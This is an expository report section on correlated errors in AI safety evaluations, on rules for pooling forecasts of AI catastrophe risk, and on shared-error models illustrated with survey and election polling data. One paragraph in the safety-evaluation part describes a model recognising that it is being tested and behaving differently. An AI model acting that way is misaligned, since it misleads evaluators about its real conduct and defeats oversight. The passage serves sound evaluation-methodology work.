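Knowing how often each pair of tests fails together is not enough to calculate how often they all do. With the pair rate of 11.1% in the example, the chance that all three miss could range from 2.2% to 11.1%, depending on whether the pairs fail on the same occasions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models it tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%.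 The gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would also make every model fail.

The same arithmetic applies to safety measures that developers combine in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that if ten techniques always fail together, using all ten gives no more protection than using one. It therefore argues that techniques with unusual weaknesses are especially valuable.

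### Common causes in safety evaluations

Several weaknesses can affect every test in a battery. Most of the measurements below come from ordinary benchmarks, so they show that these weaknesses occur, but not how often they cause a safety test to miss a danger.

Evaluators may fail at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Success depends on the instructions, tools and time the model gets. If a team uses the same poor setup for every test, all its results will be too low. Even a change of wording can have a large effect. When Fortuna and Bertalanič revised their instructions, the average error fell by 0.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.6, in the models that answered under both versions. That was a bigger improvement than averaging thirty answers typically gave. In the Colombian benchmark, two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution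 whose text the models hadn't received, so a low score there doesn't show that a model can't do the legal reasoning.

Faulty test items are another common cause. One such fault is contamination, which means that a model's training data included the questions or their answers. In the forecasting study, the models' average squared error was 0.16 to 0.18 on all the questions and 0.21 to 0.25 after Spiro removed those that had probably leaked. The difference overstates the effect of leakage, because the filter removed only questions the models had got right. Contamination makes a model look more capable, which could cause a false alarm in a test for dangerous abilities. It could also make an unsafe model look safe in a test of good conduct.

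Wrong answers in an answer key can affect every model's score at once. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the answers in their key as possible errors, although removing those items changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. Even after several rounds of expert checking, a question in the Colombian benchmark still had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

If one AI model judges every test, its mistakes also affect all the results. Kim and colleagues had individual models grade the others, with the judge's own answers as the key. Each judge gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistakes. It also marked stronger models down for right answers to questions it had missed itself. A judge that overlooks a certain kind of unsafe response may approve that kind of response in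 every test.

Simple grading programs can have the same problem. Chen found that an early version of the grader, which looked for the first letter of an answer, misread the answers of models that wrote long replies. This made one model's measured accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points and scores across the group wrong by 5 points on average. Regrading the saved answers corrected the scores without rerunning any models.

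Comparing a judge's verdicts with those of a second judge or of people can expose some of these errors. Manrique and colleagues did both for their written legal questions and found that a separate judge and human experts ranked the models in much the same order. Similar rankings do not rule out a shared error in the overall level of the scores, because a judge that was equally lenient with every model would produce the same ranking while making all the models look safer or more capable than they were.

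A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 scenarios and see no harmful act. If the scenarios are independent and typical of real use, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the model acts harmfully in fewer than about 0.3% of such situations. If the model recognizes every scenario as a test, the results show only how it behaves when tested, and running another 10,000 of the same kind would not change that. Evaluators can look for a difference by comparing test results with records of ordinary use, but a rare and dangerous behaviour may not have appeared in either.

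## Aggregation rules and the dependence they assume

An aggregation rule is a formula for combining forecasters' answers into a single estimate, whether the forecasters are people or AI models. Different rules suit different kinds of error, and for small probabilities the choice of rule can change the result by a factor of a hundred.

The example in this section has three forecasters, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 20%.

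### Means, medians and odds

The mean of the three forecasts is 8.7%:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}.$$

The arithmetic mean works well if the forecasters' errors, measured in percentage points, average out to zero. That is unlikely near the ends of the scale. Someone whose evidence supports 5% can go at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high, so random errors tend to pull the mean of several low forecasts upward. In the example, the 20% forecast accounts for more than three-quarters of the total.

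The median, or middle forecast, is 5%. It works well if about half of the forecasters are too high and half too low, however far off they are, so wild answers have little effect on it. Some ESPAI respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of automating every occupation to reach 50%. According to Adamczewski, their mean answer was 784,000 years and their median was 70.

Another rule converts each probability into odds, $p/(1-p)$, and takes their geometric mean:

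$$\text{pooled odds} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here the odds are 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 1 to 4. Their product is 1 to 7,524, and the cube root of that is about 1 to 19.6, or a probability of 4.9%. This method gives the same result as averaging the log-odds. It works well if errors balance as ratios, for example when one forecaster's odds are twice what they should be and another's are half.

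The table shows what happens when one of the three forecasts changes.

| Rule | 1%, 5%, 20% | 0.001%, 5%, 20% | 1%, 5%, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.7% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Median | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.9% | 0.5% | 8.5% |

Lowering one forecast from 1% to 0.001% hardly affects the mean but cuts the geometric mean of odds by a factor of almost ten. This sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has good reasons for such a low number, but harmful if they only meant "very unlikely". A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

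None of these rules removes a shared error. Suppose all three forecasters understate the odds by a factor of four. Without that error they would have said 3.9%, 17.4% and 50%, which have a mean of 23.8%, a median of 17.4% and a geometric mean of odds of 17.0%. With the error, each rule gives roughly a third of that figure.

### Pooling the ESPAI answers

The 1,321 answers to the 2023 ESPAI's question about extinction from AI advances have a median of 5%, but Grace and colleagues report a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Its standard error is only about 0.6 points, so sampling error can't explain the gap. The same question in 2022 had a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%.

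Both figures describe the answers correctly. The median is the view of a typical respondent. The mean is the probability a reader should adopt if they consider each respondent equally likely to be right. A reader who trusts the middle of the group more than its extremes has reason to prefer the median.

The choice also affects comparisons between groups. Before hearing a talk on the subject, the Harvard audience mentioned earlier gave a median estimate of about 50% and a mean of 50.5% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The audience's estimate was ten times the researchers' by the median, but only three times by the mean.

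For forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of rising probability over time to each person's answers, then took the mean of the curves at each year. Adamczewski used the median instead, combined the questions about tasks and occupations, and fitted more flexible curves.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
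| Mean, every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median, both questions combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116.) The last row changes all three things at once, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the median, although the choice of curve made only a small difference. But Adamczewski also compared the median and the mean on each question separately. The median always gave lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years, which makes the forecast look more certain.

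This happens because respondents disagree so much about questions such as whether every occupation will be automated by 2080 or 2100. Many give probabilities close to 0%, and many others close to 100%. Suppose 51% of respondents say 0% and 49% say 100%. If 2% of respondents switched from 0% to 100%, the median would jump from 0% to 100%, while the mean would rise from 49% to 51%. As the target year gets later and more respondents switch to high probabilities, the median climbs steeply, even if every respondent is as uncertain as before.

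Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. The geometric mean of odds was not an option, because in nearly every year some respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. An analyst can avoid this problem by making the most extreme values less extreme, but the result then depends heavily on the chosen limits. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gave roughly the same results as a geometric mean taken after raising values below 10% to 10% and lowering values above 90% to 90%. Those limits are severe for a survey that asked when the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

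### Extremizing

Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from 50%. The usual formula, which Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) discuss in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is

$$t(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}.$$

This multiplies the log-odds by $a$. With $a = 2.5$, pooled odds of 1 to 19.6 become about 1 to 1,700, so the estimate falls from 4.9% to 0.06%, far below the lowest of the three forecasts.

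An example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows why extremizing can make sense. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed coin. Each sees one toss of it come up heads and correctly says 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the best combined estimate is still 2/3. If they saw different tosses, the coin has come up heads twice, and the best estimate is 4/5. The odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1, which is extremizing with $a = 2$. But both cases produce the same pair of forecasts, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether to extremize.

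Baron and colleagues argue for extremizing pooled forecasts, or moving them away from 50%, for two reasons. The first is that forecasters who each have different evidence keep their forecasts closer to 50% to allow for what they haven't seen. This is sensible for an individual but makes the pooled forecast too cautious. The second is that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean toward 50%. This second problem doesn't affect the median and arguably doesn't affect the geometric mean of odds.

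A test of the formula used 80 questions about international events. For the mean, the best value of $a$ was 2.43 among forecasters who rated themselves as more expert and 3.08 among the others. For the median, the best values were 1.78 and 2.34, respectively. Extremizing the less expert group's mean lowered its average squared error from 0.196 to 0.139, slightly below the error of the experts' extremized mean.

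These gains are large, but Baron and colleagues chose $a$ by fitting it to known outcomes, which don't exist for AI catastrophes. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the related objection that $a$ gives the analyst one more number to choose. In the example, lowering $a$ from 2.5 to 1.78 raises the result more than eightfold, to 0.5%.

The formula also treats 50% as the forecasters' starting point. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing more precisely as moving away from a prior probability, meaning what people would have said before seeing their own evidence. With a prior of $p_0$, the rule becomes

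$$\text{logit}(t) = \text{logit}(p_0) + a\,[\text{logit}(p) - \text{logit}(p_0)].$$

| Prior probability | Pooled forecast of 4.9% after extremizing with a = 2.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 37% |

If the forecasters started with a prior of 1%, their evidence on the whole raised their estimates, so combining separate pieces of that evidence should raise the estimate further. Few people would start with a prior of 50% for an event that has never happened, but there is no agreed prior for an AI catastrophe.

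Extremizing is most harmful when forecasters share a bias toward low probabilities. Multiplying the log-odds by $a$ also multiplies the shared error in the log-odds by $a$. In the example where everyone understates the odds by a factor of four, extremizing with $a = 2.5$ increases the understatement to a factor of $4^{2.5}$, or 32. The result is 0.06%, instead of the 1.8% the same rule would have given without the bias. Because the forecasts all err in the same direction, the rule amplifies the bias as if it were evidence that several people had found separately.

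Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar recommend plain averaging for people who work closely together and stronger extremizing for people who draw on different sources. AI researchers who have read the same papers are closer to the first group, as are XPT participants, who debated for months.

### Bias, information and noise

Whether to extremize depends on why forecasters disagree. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a model that separates useful evidence from two kinds of error. Let $Z^*$ be the sum of all the evidence for and against an event, which happens if $Z^*$ is positive. Let $Z$ be a forecaster's reading of that evidence. Then

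$$\text{bias} = E[Z] - E[Z^*],$$

$$\text{information} = \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*),$$

$$\text{noise} = \text{Var}(Z) - \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*).$$

Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in a forecaster's judgments that is related to what determines the outcome. Noise is the remaining variation, such as a reaction to an irrelevant news story. Estimating all three requires many questions with known outcomes.

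The forecasts came from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, funded by the US intelligence community. The researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, then compared forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. Superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained people working alone. In the model, lower noise reduced the untrained group's error by 23.5%, lower bias by 15.0% and better information by 8.1%. Less erratic forecasting therefore accounted for about half of the superforecasters' modelled advantage.

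The superforecasters had also worked in teams, which could account for part of this. But when the researchers compared them with ordinary forecasters who had training and teammates, noise still contributed the most, at 16.9%, followed by bias at 10.0% and information at 6.4%. The evidence on bias is the least certain. The probability that superforecasters were less biased than the untrained group was 90%, compared with nearly 100% for the differences in the other two components.

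Averaging also reduces noise, so a crowd of ordinary forecasters can gain some of the superforecasters' advantage. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), the same team applied the model to aggregation rules. For untrained individuals, the mean lowered the squared error by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but raised it by about 0.02 by increasing bias and reducing information. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts removed most of the added bias, as did averaging on a stretched scale much like log-odds. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped only a little.

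The researchers also tried a more complex rule that estimates how much of the disagreement comes from separate evidence and extremizes accordingly. It was the most accurate statistical rule for people working alone. It did worse than averaging on the stretched scale for crowds almost entirely of teammates, because it treated some of their noise as separate evidence.

In this model, bias covers only errors that lean the same way across the whole set of questions, so noise can include errors that all forecasters share. If one misleading report makes everyone's forecast too high on one question, and another makes everyone's too low on the next, both errors count as noise. Averaging the forecasts on each question does not remove them.

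Superforecasters' low bias on political questions a month ahead is also weak evidence about their bias on questions that resolve in 2100. Even in the tournament, this advantage disappeared about ten days before questions closed, when their average forecasts of change fell below the rate at which change occurred. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some superforecasters were pushing their forecasts toward zero to win.

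### Weighting by past accuracy

If some forecasters have been more accurate than others, a weighted average can give them more influence:

$$\hat{p} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n, \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1.$$

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy helps if it predicts their accuracy on the question at hand. When errors are independent and unbiased, the best weights are inversely proportional to each forecaster's error variance. If three forecasters say 1%, 5% and 20%, giving half the weight to the 1% forecast and splitting the rest equally produces 6.8%, while giving half to the 20% forecast produces 11.5%.

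If each forecast is the right probability plus a shared error $b$ plus an individual error, any such weighting leaves all of $b$ in the result, because the weights add up to one. Weighting can reduce a bias that only some people have, if they can be identified from their track records. In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to people's long-run risk estimates, so weighting by accuracy would probably change the pooled estimates very little.

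Analysts can also use past outcomes to correct the pooled forecast directly. One method in the 2022 study multiplies the pooled score by one number and adds another, with both chosen to fit earlier results. The added number can remove a stable bias. If a long record showed that a panel always understated the odds by a factor of four, the correction would raise a forecast of 4.9% to 17%. For AI catastrophes, the record would have to come from other kinds of questions, where the bias might be different. American pollsters' experience in 2026 suggests that a correction for past errors can become a shared error.

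### Asking what others will say

Some rules also use forecasters' predictions of other people's answers. Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose 65% of people say "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people predicted that 75% would. "No" is more popular than predicted, so the rule selects it, correctly, since the capital is Harrisburg. The rule works here because people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, while those who say "yes" have no reason to expect much disagreement.

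For numerical estimates, Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, developed a method called pivoting. Let $\bar{f}$ be the mean of people's own estimates and $\bar{g}$ the mean of their guesses about everyone else's average. The pivoted estimate is

$$\hat{T} = \bar{f} + k(\bar{f} - \bar{g}).$$

People know the public evidence others have seen but not their private evidence, so their guesses about others' forecasts rely more on public evidence than their own forecasts do. This puts $\bar{g}$ closer to the public evidence than $\bar{f}$ is, so moving the estimate from $\bar{f}$ further away from $\bar{g}$ reduces the overcounting.

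In the earlier example of ten forecasters and a published trend, the trend pointed to 2050, the private evidence averaged 2040, and weighting them equally produced a mean forecast of 2045. Each forecaster's best guess about another's private evidence is their own forecast, which averages 2045, so they expect the others to say about 2047.5, halfway between 2045 and 2050. The gap between the mean forecast and this expectation is −2.5 years, and with $k = 2$ the pivoted estimate is 2040, the correct answer.

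The ideal $k$ is one divided by the product of the share of people with private evidence and the weight they give it. In this example that is 1/(1 × 0.5), or 2, but in practice an analyst doesn't know the share or the weight. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" uses $k = 1$. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proves that in large crowds, under the model's assumptions, 2 is the largest $k$ that never does worse on average than the ordinary mean.

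Rilling's version beat the mean in all twelve sets of experimental data. It lowered the typical error by 9% when people estimated calories in pictures of food and by 25% on one set of trivia questions. But the reductions were 3% and 1% for basketball games, the only real future events in the data.

The three catastrophe forecasts have a mean of 8.7%. If the forecasters expect the others to average 10%, pivoting with $k = 2$ lowers the estimate to 6%. If they expect 7%, it raises the estimate to 12%, and if they expect 14%, it gives −2%. Rilling replaces impossible results like this with the nearest valid probability. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the minimal pivot helped most when the true probability was near 50% and less when it was close to 0 or 100%, so it may be least useful for small risks.

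Pivoting can't remove a bias that everyone holds without knowing it. Suppose the private evidence in the trend example is also misleading and averages 2046 instead of 2040. The mean forecast is then 2048, people expect the others to say 2049, and pivoting gives 2046. It removes the extra weight on the trend but leaves the six-year error in the private evidence. The surprisingly popular rule fails in the same way when everyone believes that Philadelphia is the capital and expects others to agree, because no answer is then more popular than predicted.

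The AI surveys mostly haven't collected the answers these methods need. LEAP's scenario question asked experts how they expected the panel to vote, but not for their own probabilities. The ESPAI asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence. Ten percent said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", but pivoting requires a numerical answer.

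### The same forecasts from different panels

A better aggregation rule can limit the effect of outliers, reduce noise and, with suitable extra questions, keep public evidence from being counted repeatedly. It can't detect a shared bias from the forecasts alone, because two panels could both answer 1%, 5% and 20% even if only one of them is biased. The unbiased panel's middle answer of 5% might be close to the best estimate, while the other panel might understate the odds by a factor of four, which would make the best estimate about 17%. Any rule that uses only those three numbers gives the same result for both panels, so it must be wrong for at least one. Asking panelists to predict each other's answers doesn't help if the bias affects those predictions equally. An analyst needs outside evidence to tell the panels apart, such as outcomes on similar questions. Without it, the analyst can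 only add an error term to the pooled estimate, wide enough to include both 5% and 17%.

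## Estimating shared error and widening the uncertainty

An analyst who adds an error term for shared error has to decide how large to make it, and the answers to the question can't settle that. In the notation used so far, person $i$ answers $x_i = T + b + e_i$, where $T$ is the truth, $b$ the shared error and $e_i$ the individual error. Now raise the truth by any amount $c$ and lower the shared error by the same amount:

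$$x_i = (T + c) + (b - c) + e_i.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to $T$, the log-odds that the evidence supports, and subtracting it from the shared error $b$ leaves every answer unchanged. If a panel's pooled estimate is 5%, its members may have no shared error, or the evidence may support 17% while they all understate the odds by a factor of four. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because $c$ cancels out of their answers too. Statisticians say that $T$ and $b$ are not identified, which means that many combinations of the two fit the data equally well.

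Election researchers can separate the two because the vote count reveals $T$, which polls measure only with error. Without the vote count, Tierney and Volfovsky's model would fit the same polls just as well with more support for one candidate and a larger bias against that candidate.

An analyst with outside information about $T$, such as another panel's estimate, can learn something about $b$ from an unresolved question, but the conclusion is only as reliable as that information.

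### What LEAP's two halves leave out

The LEAP team divides the variation in its experts' forecasts into uncertainty within experts (49%) and disagreement between them (51%). Each expert gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to those three numbers, combine the distributions of all the experts and split the variance of the result:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of } \sigma_i^2 + \text{variance of } \mu_i.$$

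Here $\mu_i$ is the mean of expert $i$'s distribution and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. For the share of work hours that generative AI will assist, the combined distribution has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. The share of the variance due to experts' own uncertainty falls from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030. For 2030, that gives a standard deviation of about 16 points within experts and 15 between them.

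If all three numbers from every expert were 7 points higher, the width of each expert's range and the distances between experts would stay the same, so the split for 2030 would still be 53% to 47%. The two shares add up to 100% because they divide the variation in the answers. A shared error doesn't vary between answers, so neither share includes it.

Experts can allow for shared error by giving wider ranges, and some may have done so. One wrote that predicting breakthroughs is "notoriously difficult, hence broad confidence intervals". The combined distribution can also be too wide, because combining forecasts adds the disagreement between experts to ranges that may already have been wide enough. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a poorly calibrated one. Only outcomes can show whether the distribution is too wide or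 too narrow.

### Evidence about the size of the error

The best evidence about the size of the shared error comes from questions that have resolved. Let $t$ be the standard deviation of the shared error over many questions. If the shared error averages zero, $t^2$ is roughly the average squared error of the pooled forecasts minus their average sampling variance.

Four of the AI Digest's forecasts for 2025 were for test scores in percent, so their errors can be measured in log-odds. On this scale, an error of 1 means the odds are wrong by a factor of 2.7.

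| Test | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |

The squared errors average 0.42, which gives a $t$ of about 0.65 if sampling error was small. But with only four questions, the 95% interval for $t$ would run from 0.4 to 1.9 even if the errors were independent and normally distributed. The errors are probably related, so the uncertainty is larger than that.

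Test scores a year ahead are also much easier to forecast than catastrophes decades ahead. For the harder questions, an analyst can look at how much the answers change with the wording or the panel. If two answers to the same question differ, at least one of them is wrong by at least half the difference.

| Comparison | Median answers | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023: extinction from AI advances, or from loss of control | 5% and 10% | 0.75 |
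| ESPAI and the 2019 survey: "extremely bad" outcome | 5% and 2% | 0.95 |
| XPT: AI experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% and 0.38% | 2.1 |
| Members of the public: extinction as a percentage, or as "1 in X" | 5% and 1 in 15 million | 13.6 |

Some of these gaps have other causes. For example, the 2019 survey defined human-level AI differently, and the public's second set of answers followed a list of rare events. The XPT comparison is cleaner because both groups answered the same question. Their answers differ by 2.1, so at least one group must be off by about 1.05 or more. If each group's error were an independent draw with standard deviation $t$, a typical gap would be 1.4 times $t$, so this gap suggests a $t$ of about 1.5. That estimate is based on a single observation, from a tournament that brought together people likely to disagree.

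For an expert panel's estimate of catastrophic risk, a $t$ of 1 is a reasonable starting point, and values between 0.5 and 2 are plausible. These numbers are a judgment, informed by a few measurements of other things. If experts' answers change as much as the public's did when a question asks for odds instead of percentages, even 2 is far too small.

### A pooled estimate with a shared error

The simplest model adds the shared error to the sampling error on the log-odds scale:

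$$\text{logit}(\hat{p}) = \text{logit}(p) + b + \varepsilon, \qquad b \sim N(0, t^2), \quad \varepsilon \sim N(0, s^2).$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the pooled estimate and $\varepsilon$ the sampling error, with standard deviation $s$. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the "true" probability $p$ needs a definition. It can stand for the probability that forecasters with the same evidence would give if they didn't share the panel's mistakes. Before seeing the panel's answers, the analyst treats all values of $\text{logit}(p)$ as equally plausible. The 95% interval is then

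$$\text{logit}(\hat{p}) \pm 1.96\sqrt{t^2 + s^2}.$$

Suppose a pooled estimate is 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds, with a sampling error of 0.05. (The ESPAI's mean answer on extinction has a sampling error of about 0.04 on this scale.) With no shared error, the interval runs from −3.04 to −2.85, or from 4.6% to 5.5%. With $t = 1$, it runs from −4.91 to −0.98, or from 0.7% to 27%. This wider interval would be practically the same if the survey had reached everyone, because sampling error contributes so little to it.

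| Shared error $t$ | 95% interval | Single probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% to 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% to 12% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 0.7% to 27% | 7.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% to 50% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 73% | 13.4% |

The last column averages $p$ over all the possible shared errors. Someone who accepts the model should use this average when betting on the event. It rises with $t$ because multiplying the odds by some factor raises a 5% probability by more than dividing them by the same factor lowers it. If the odds are equally likely to be 2.7 times too low or 2.7 times too high, the right figure is either 12.5% or 1.9%, and the average of those is 7.2%. The rise depends on the assumption that errors are symmetric as ratios. If they were symmetric in percentage points, the average would stay at 5%.

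The normal distribution also makes very large errors extremely rare, which is hard to justify for a question without precedent. Student's t-distribution, a common alternative, has heavier tails. With four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation of 1, it leaves the 95% interval almost unchanged and gives a single probability of 7.1%. But the 99% interval widens from 0.4%–41% to 0.2%–58%, and the chance that the right estimate is above 50% rises from 0.16% to 0.7%. The shape of the distribution therefore matters, as well as $t$, to anyone mainly concerned with the worst cases.

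The model also makes the XPT's results easier to reconcile. If we set $t = 1$ and ignore sampling error, the AI experts' 3% becomes a range of 0.4% to 18%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes a range of 0.05% to 2.6%. The ranges overlap between 0.4% and 2.6%.

### Questions that share a cause

Errors on different questions can come from the same mistake, such as a wrong belief about the pace of AI. To allow for this, the shared error on question $j$ can be split into two parts:

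$$b_j = \lambda_j c + d_j.$$

Here $c$ is the error about pace, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly question $j$ depends on it, and $d_j$ is the shared error that belongs to that question alone. (This $c$ has nothing to do with the arbitrary constant in the earlier equation.)

If the errors in a report's risk estimates share a cause, the estimates are more likely to all be too low. With $t = 1$, each estimate has a 16% chance of understating the odds by a factor of 2.7 or more. The chance that two estimates both do so is 2.5% if their errors are independent and 6.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

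When errors share a common cause, outcomes on one question can also improve the estimate on another. Suppose $c$ has a standard deviation of 1, and a catastrophe question has $\lambda = 0.5$ and a $d$ with standard deviation 0.87, so its total shared error still has a standard deviation of 1. If resolved forecasts show that the panel underestimated the pace of AI by exactly 1, the best estimate of the risk rises by 0.5 in log-odds, from 5% to 8%, and the interval becomes 1.6% to 32%.

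That interval is only slightly narrower on the log-odds scale, even though the example assumes perfect knowledge of the panel's error about pace. More resolved questions about test scores would not narrow it further, because they carry no information about $d$. $\lambda$ is also a guess until some questions about harm have resolved.

### Bounds without assumptions about non-respondents

The economist Charles Manski takes a different approach to non-response. He asks what range of results is possible if nothing at all is known about the people who didn't answer. If a share $r$ of the population answers and a share $m$ of them agree with some statement, the share of the whole population that agrees is

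$$rm + (1-r)u,$$

where $u$ is the unknown share among non-respondents. It can be anything from 0 to 1. With 15% answering and 40% of them agreeing, the population share lies between 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% and 6% + 85% = 91%. The width of the interval equals the share of people who didn't answer. Meng's formula gives the same range if the response correlation can take any possible value.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, applied this to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters had called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who named one of the two candidates, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about non-respondents, the result becomes 50.1% plus or minus 49.3. (Their "total margin of error"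 is the largest possible typical error, so unlike the conventional margin it doesn't include the factor of 1.96.)

Assumptions about non-respondents narrow the range considerably. If between 30% and 70% of them supported Trump, the margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If they were up to 10 points less favourable to Trump than respondents, and never more favourable, the estimate is 49.5% plus or minus 5.1, so that assumption alone turns Trump's clear lead into a near tie. Weighting by age or education doesn't narrow the no-assumption range, because non-respondents within each group could still hold any view.

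For the ESPAI, the bounds show how much a claim depends on assumptions about non-respondents. On the "extremely bad" question, 57.8% of respondents gave a chance of at least 5%. With a 15% response rate, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. It would be a majority only if at least 48.6% of non-respondents also gave a chance of at least 5%, which is about 9 points below the respondents' share. The bounds don't limit the median answer, because non-respondents are the majority and could move it anywhere from 0% to 100%.

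According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran considered such bounds in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too conservative, and Manski later applied the idea to many other problems. But *Bounding MrP* (2026) uses bounds for estimates of local opinion where the census tables are incomplete, and finds them narrow enough to be informative. It also recommends them as a check on ordinary estimates, since wide bounds mean that a precise figure depends on strong assumptions.

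Manski's bounds address a different problem from the model with $t$. They account for what non-respondents might have said, but not for whether the profession is right. If every researcher answered, the interval from 6% to 91% would shrink to a single number, but that number could still be far off because of an error the researchers share about AI.

### Shifting an estimate or only widening it

If a panel's past errors were mostly in one direction, we might shift its next estimate the other way. We can test this simply with American polls. The table takes the average misses that Pasek and colleagues report and subtracts the previous election's miss from each. A plus sign means that the polls were too favourable to the Democrat.

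| Year | National polls, as published | National polls, shifted | State polls, as published | State polls, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | +1.4 | +4.7 | +1.1 | +2.8 |
| 2008 | −0.1 | −1.5 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| 2012 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| 2016 | +1.0 | +4.0 | +3.3 | +5.2 |
| 2020 | +3.7 | +2.7 | +4.0 | +0.7 |
| 2024 | +2.5 | −1.2 | +2.6 | −1.4 |
| Average size | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

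The shift helped in 2020 and 2024, but across all six elections it increased the average national error and left the average state error the same. Shifting by half of the previous miss would have helped the state polls slightly (1.9 points) and still harmed the national ones (2.2). Six elections is a small sample, but it gives little support to the idea that the previous error is the best guess at the next one.

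Pollsters try to correct the cause of an error rather than simply subtract a number from their results. This should work better if they have found the right cause. Clinton and colleagues found that even weighting the 2020 polls to a reasonable target for the 2016 vote didn't fully remove the error. To reproduce the actual 2020 result, the task force had to give Trump a much larger 2016 margin than he actually had. A media pollster quoted in The Hill said of the corrections made after 2016 that "it didn't necessarily help us".

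Weighting polls by respondents' 2020 vote probably helped in 2024, although Pasek and colleagues found that results varied between firms and some did about as well without it. They warned that matching a poll too closely to the past electorate could make it less responsive to real change.

There were also reasons not to carry the correction toward Republicans into 2026. Polls had shown almost no average lean in the two previous midterms (+0.1 points in 2018 and −0.6 in 2022). RealClearPolling's *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* (2025) argued after the November 2025 elections that samples suited to 2024 would not work when Trump wasn't on the ballot. Before the midterms, Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) advised against discounting the Democrats' lead on the basis of past polling bias. Democrats then beat their polling averages by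 3.5 points on average. Someone who had subtracted 2.7 points from those averages to correct for the polls' average lean across all contests in 2024 would have missed by about 6 points.

Widening the interval would have worked better. The seven national misses from 2000 to 2024 were typically 2.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of 4.8 points either way, or 5.8 after allowing for the small number of elections. The average miss of 3.5 points in 2026 falls inside both ranges. The miss on the national House vote was about 5 points, since Democrats led by about 9 in the polls and were on course to win by about 14. That miss falls just outside the narrower range and inside the wider one.

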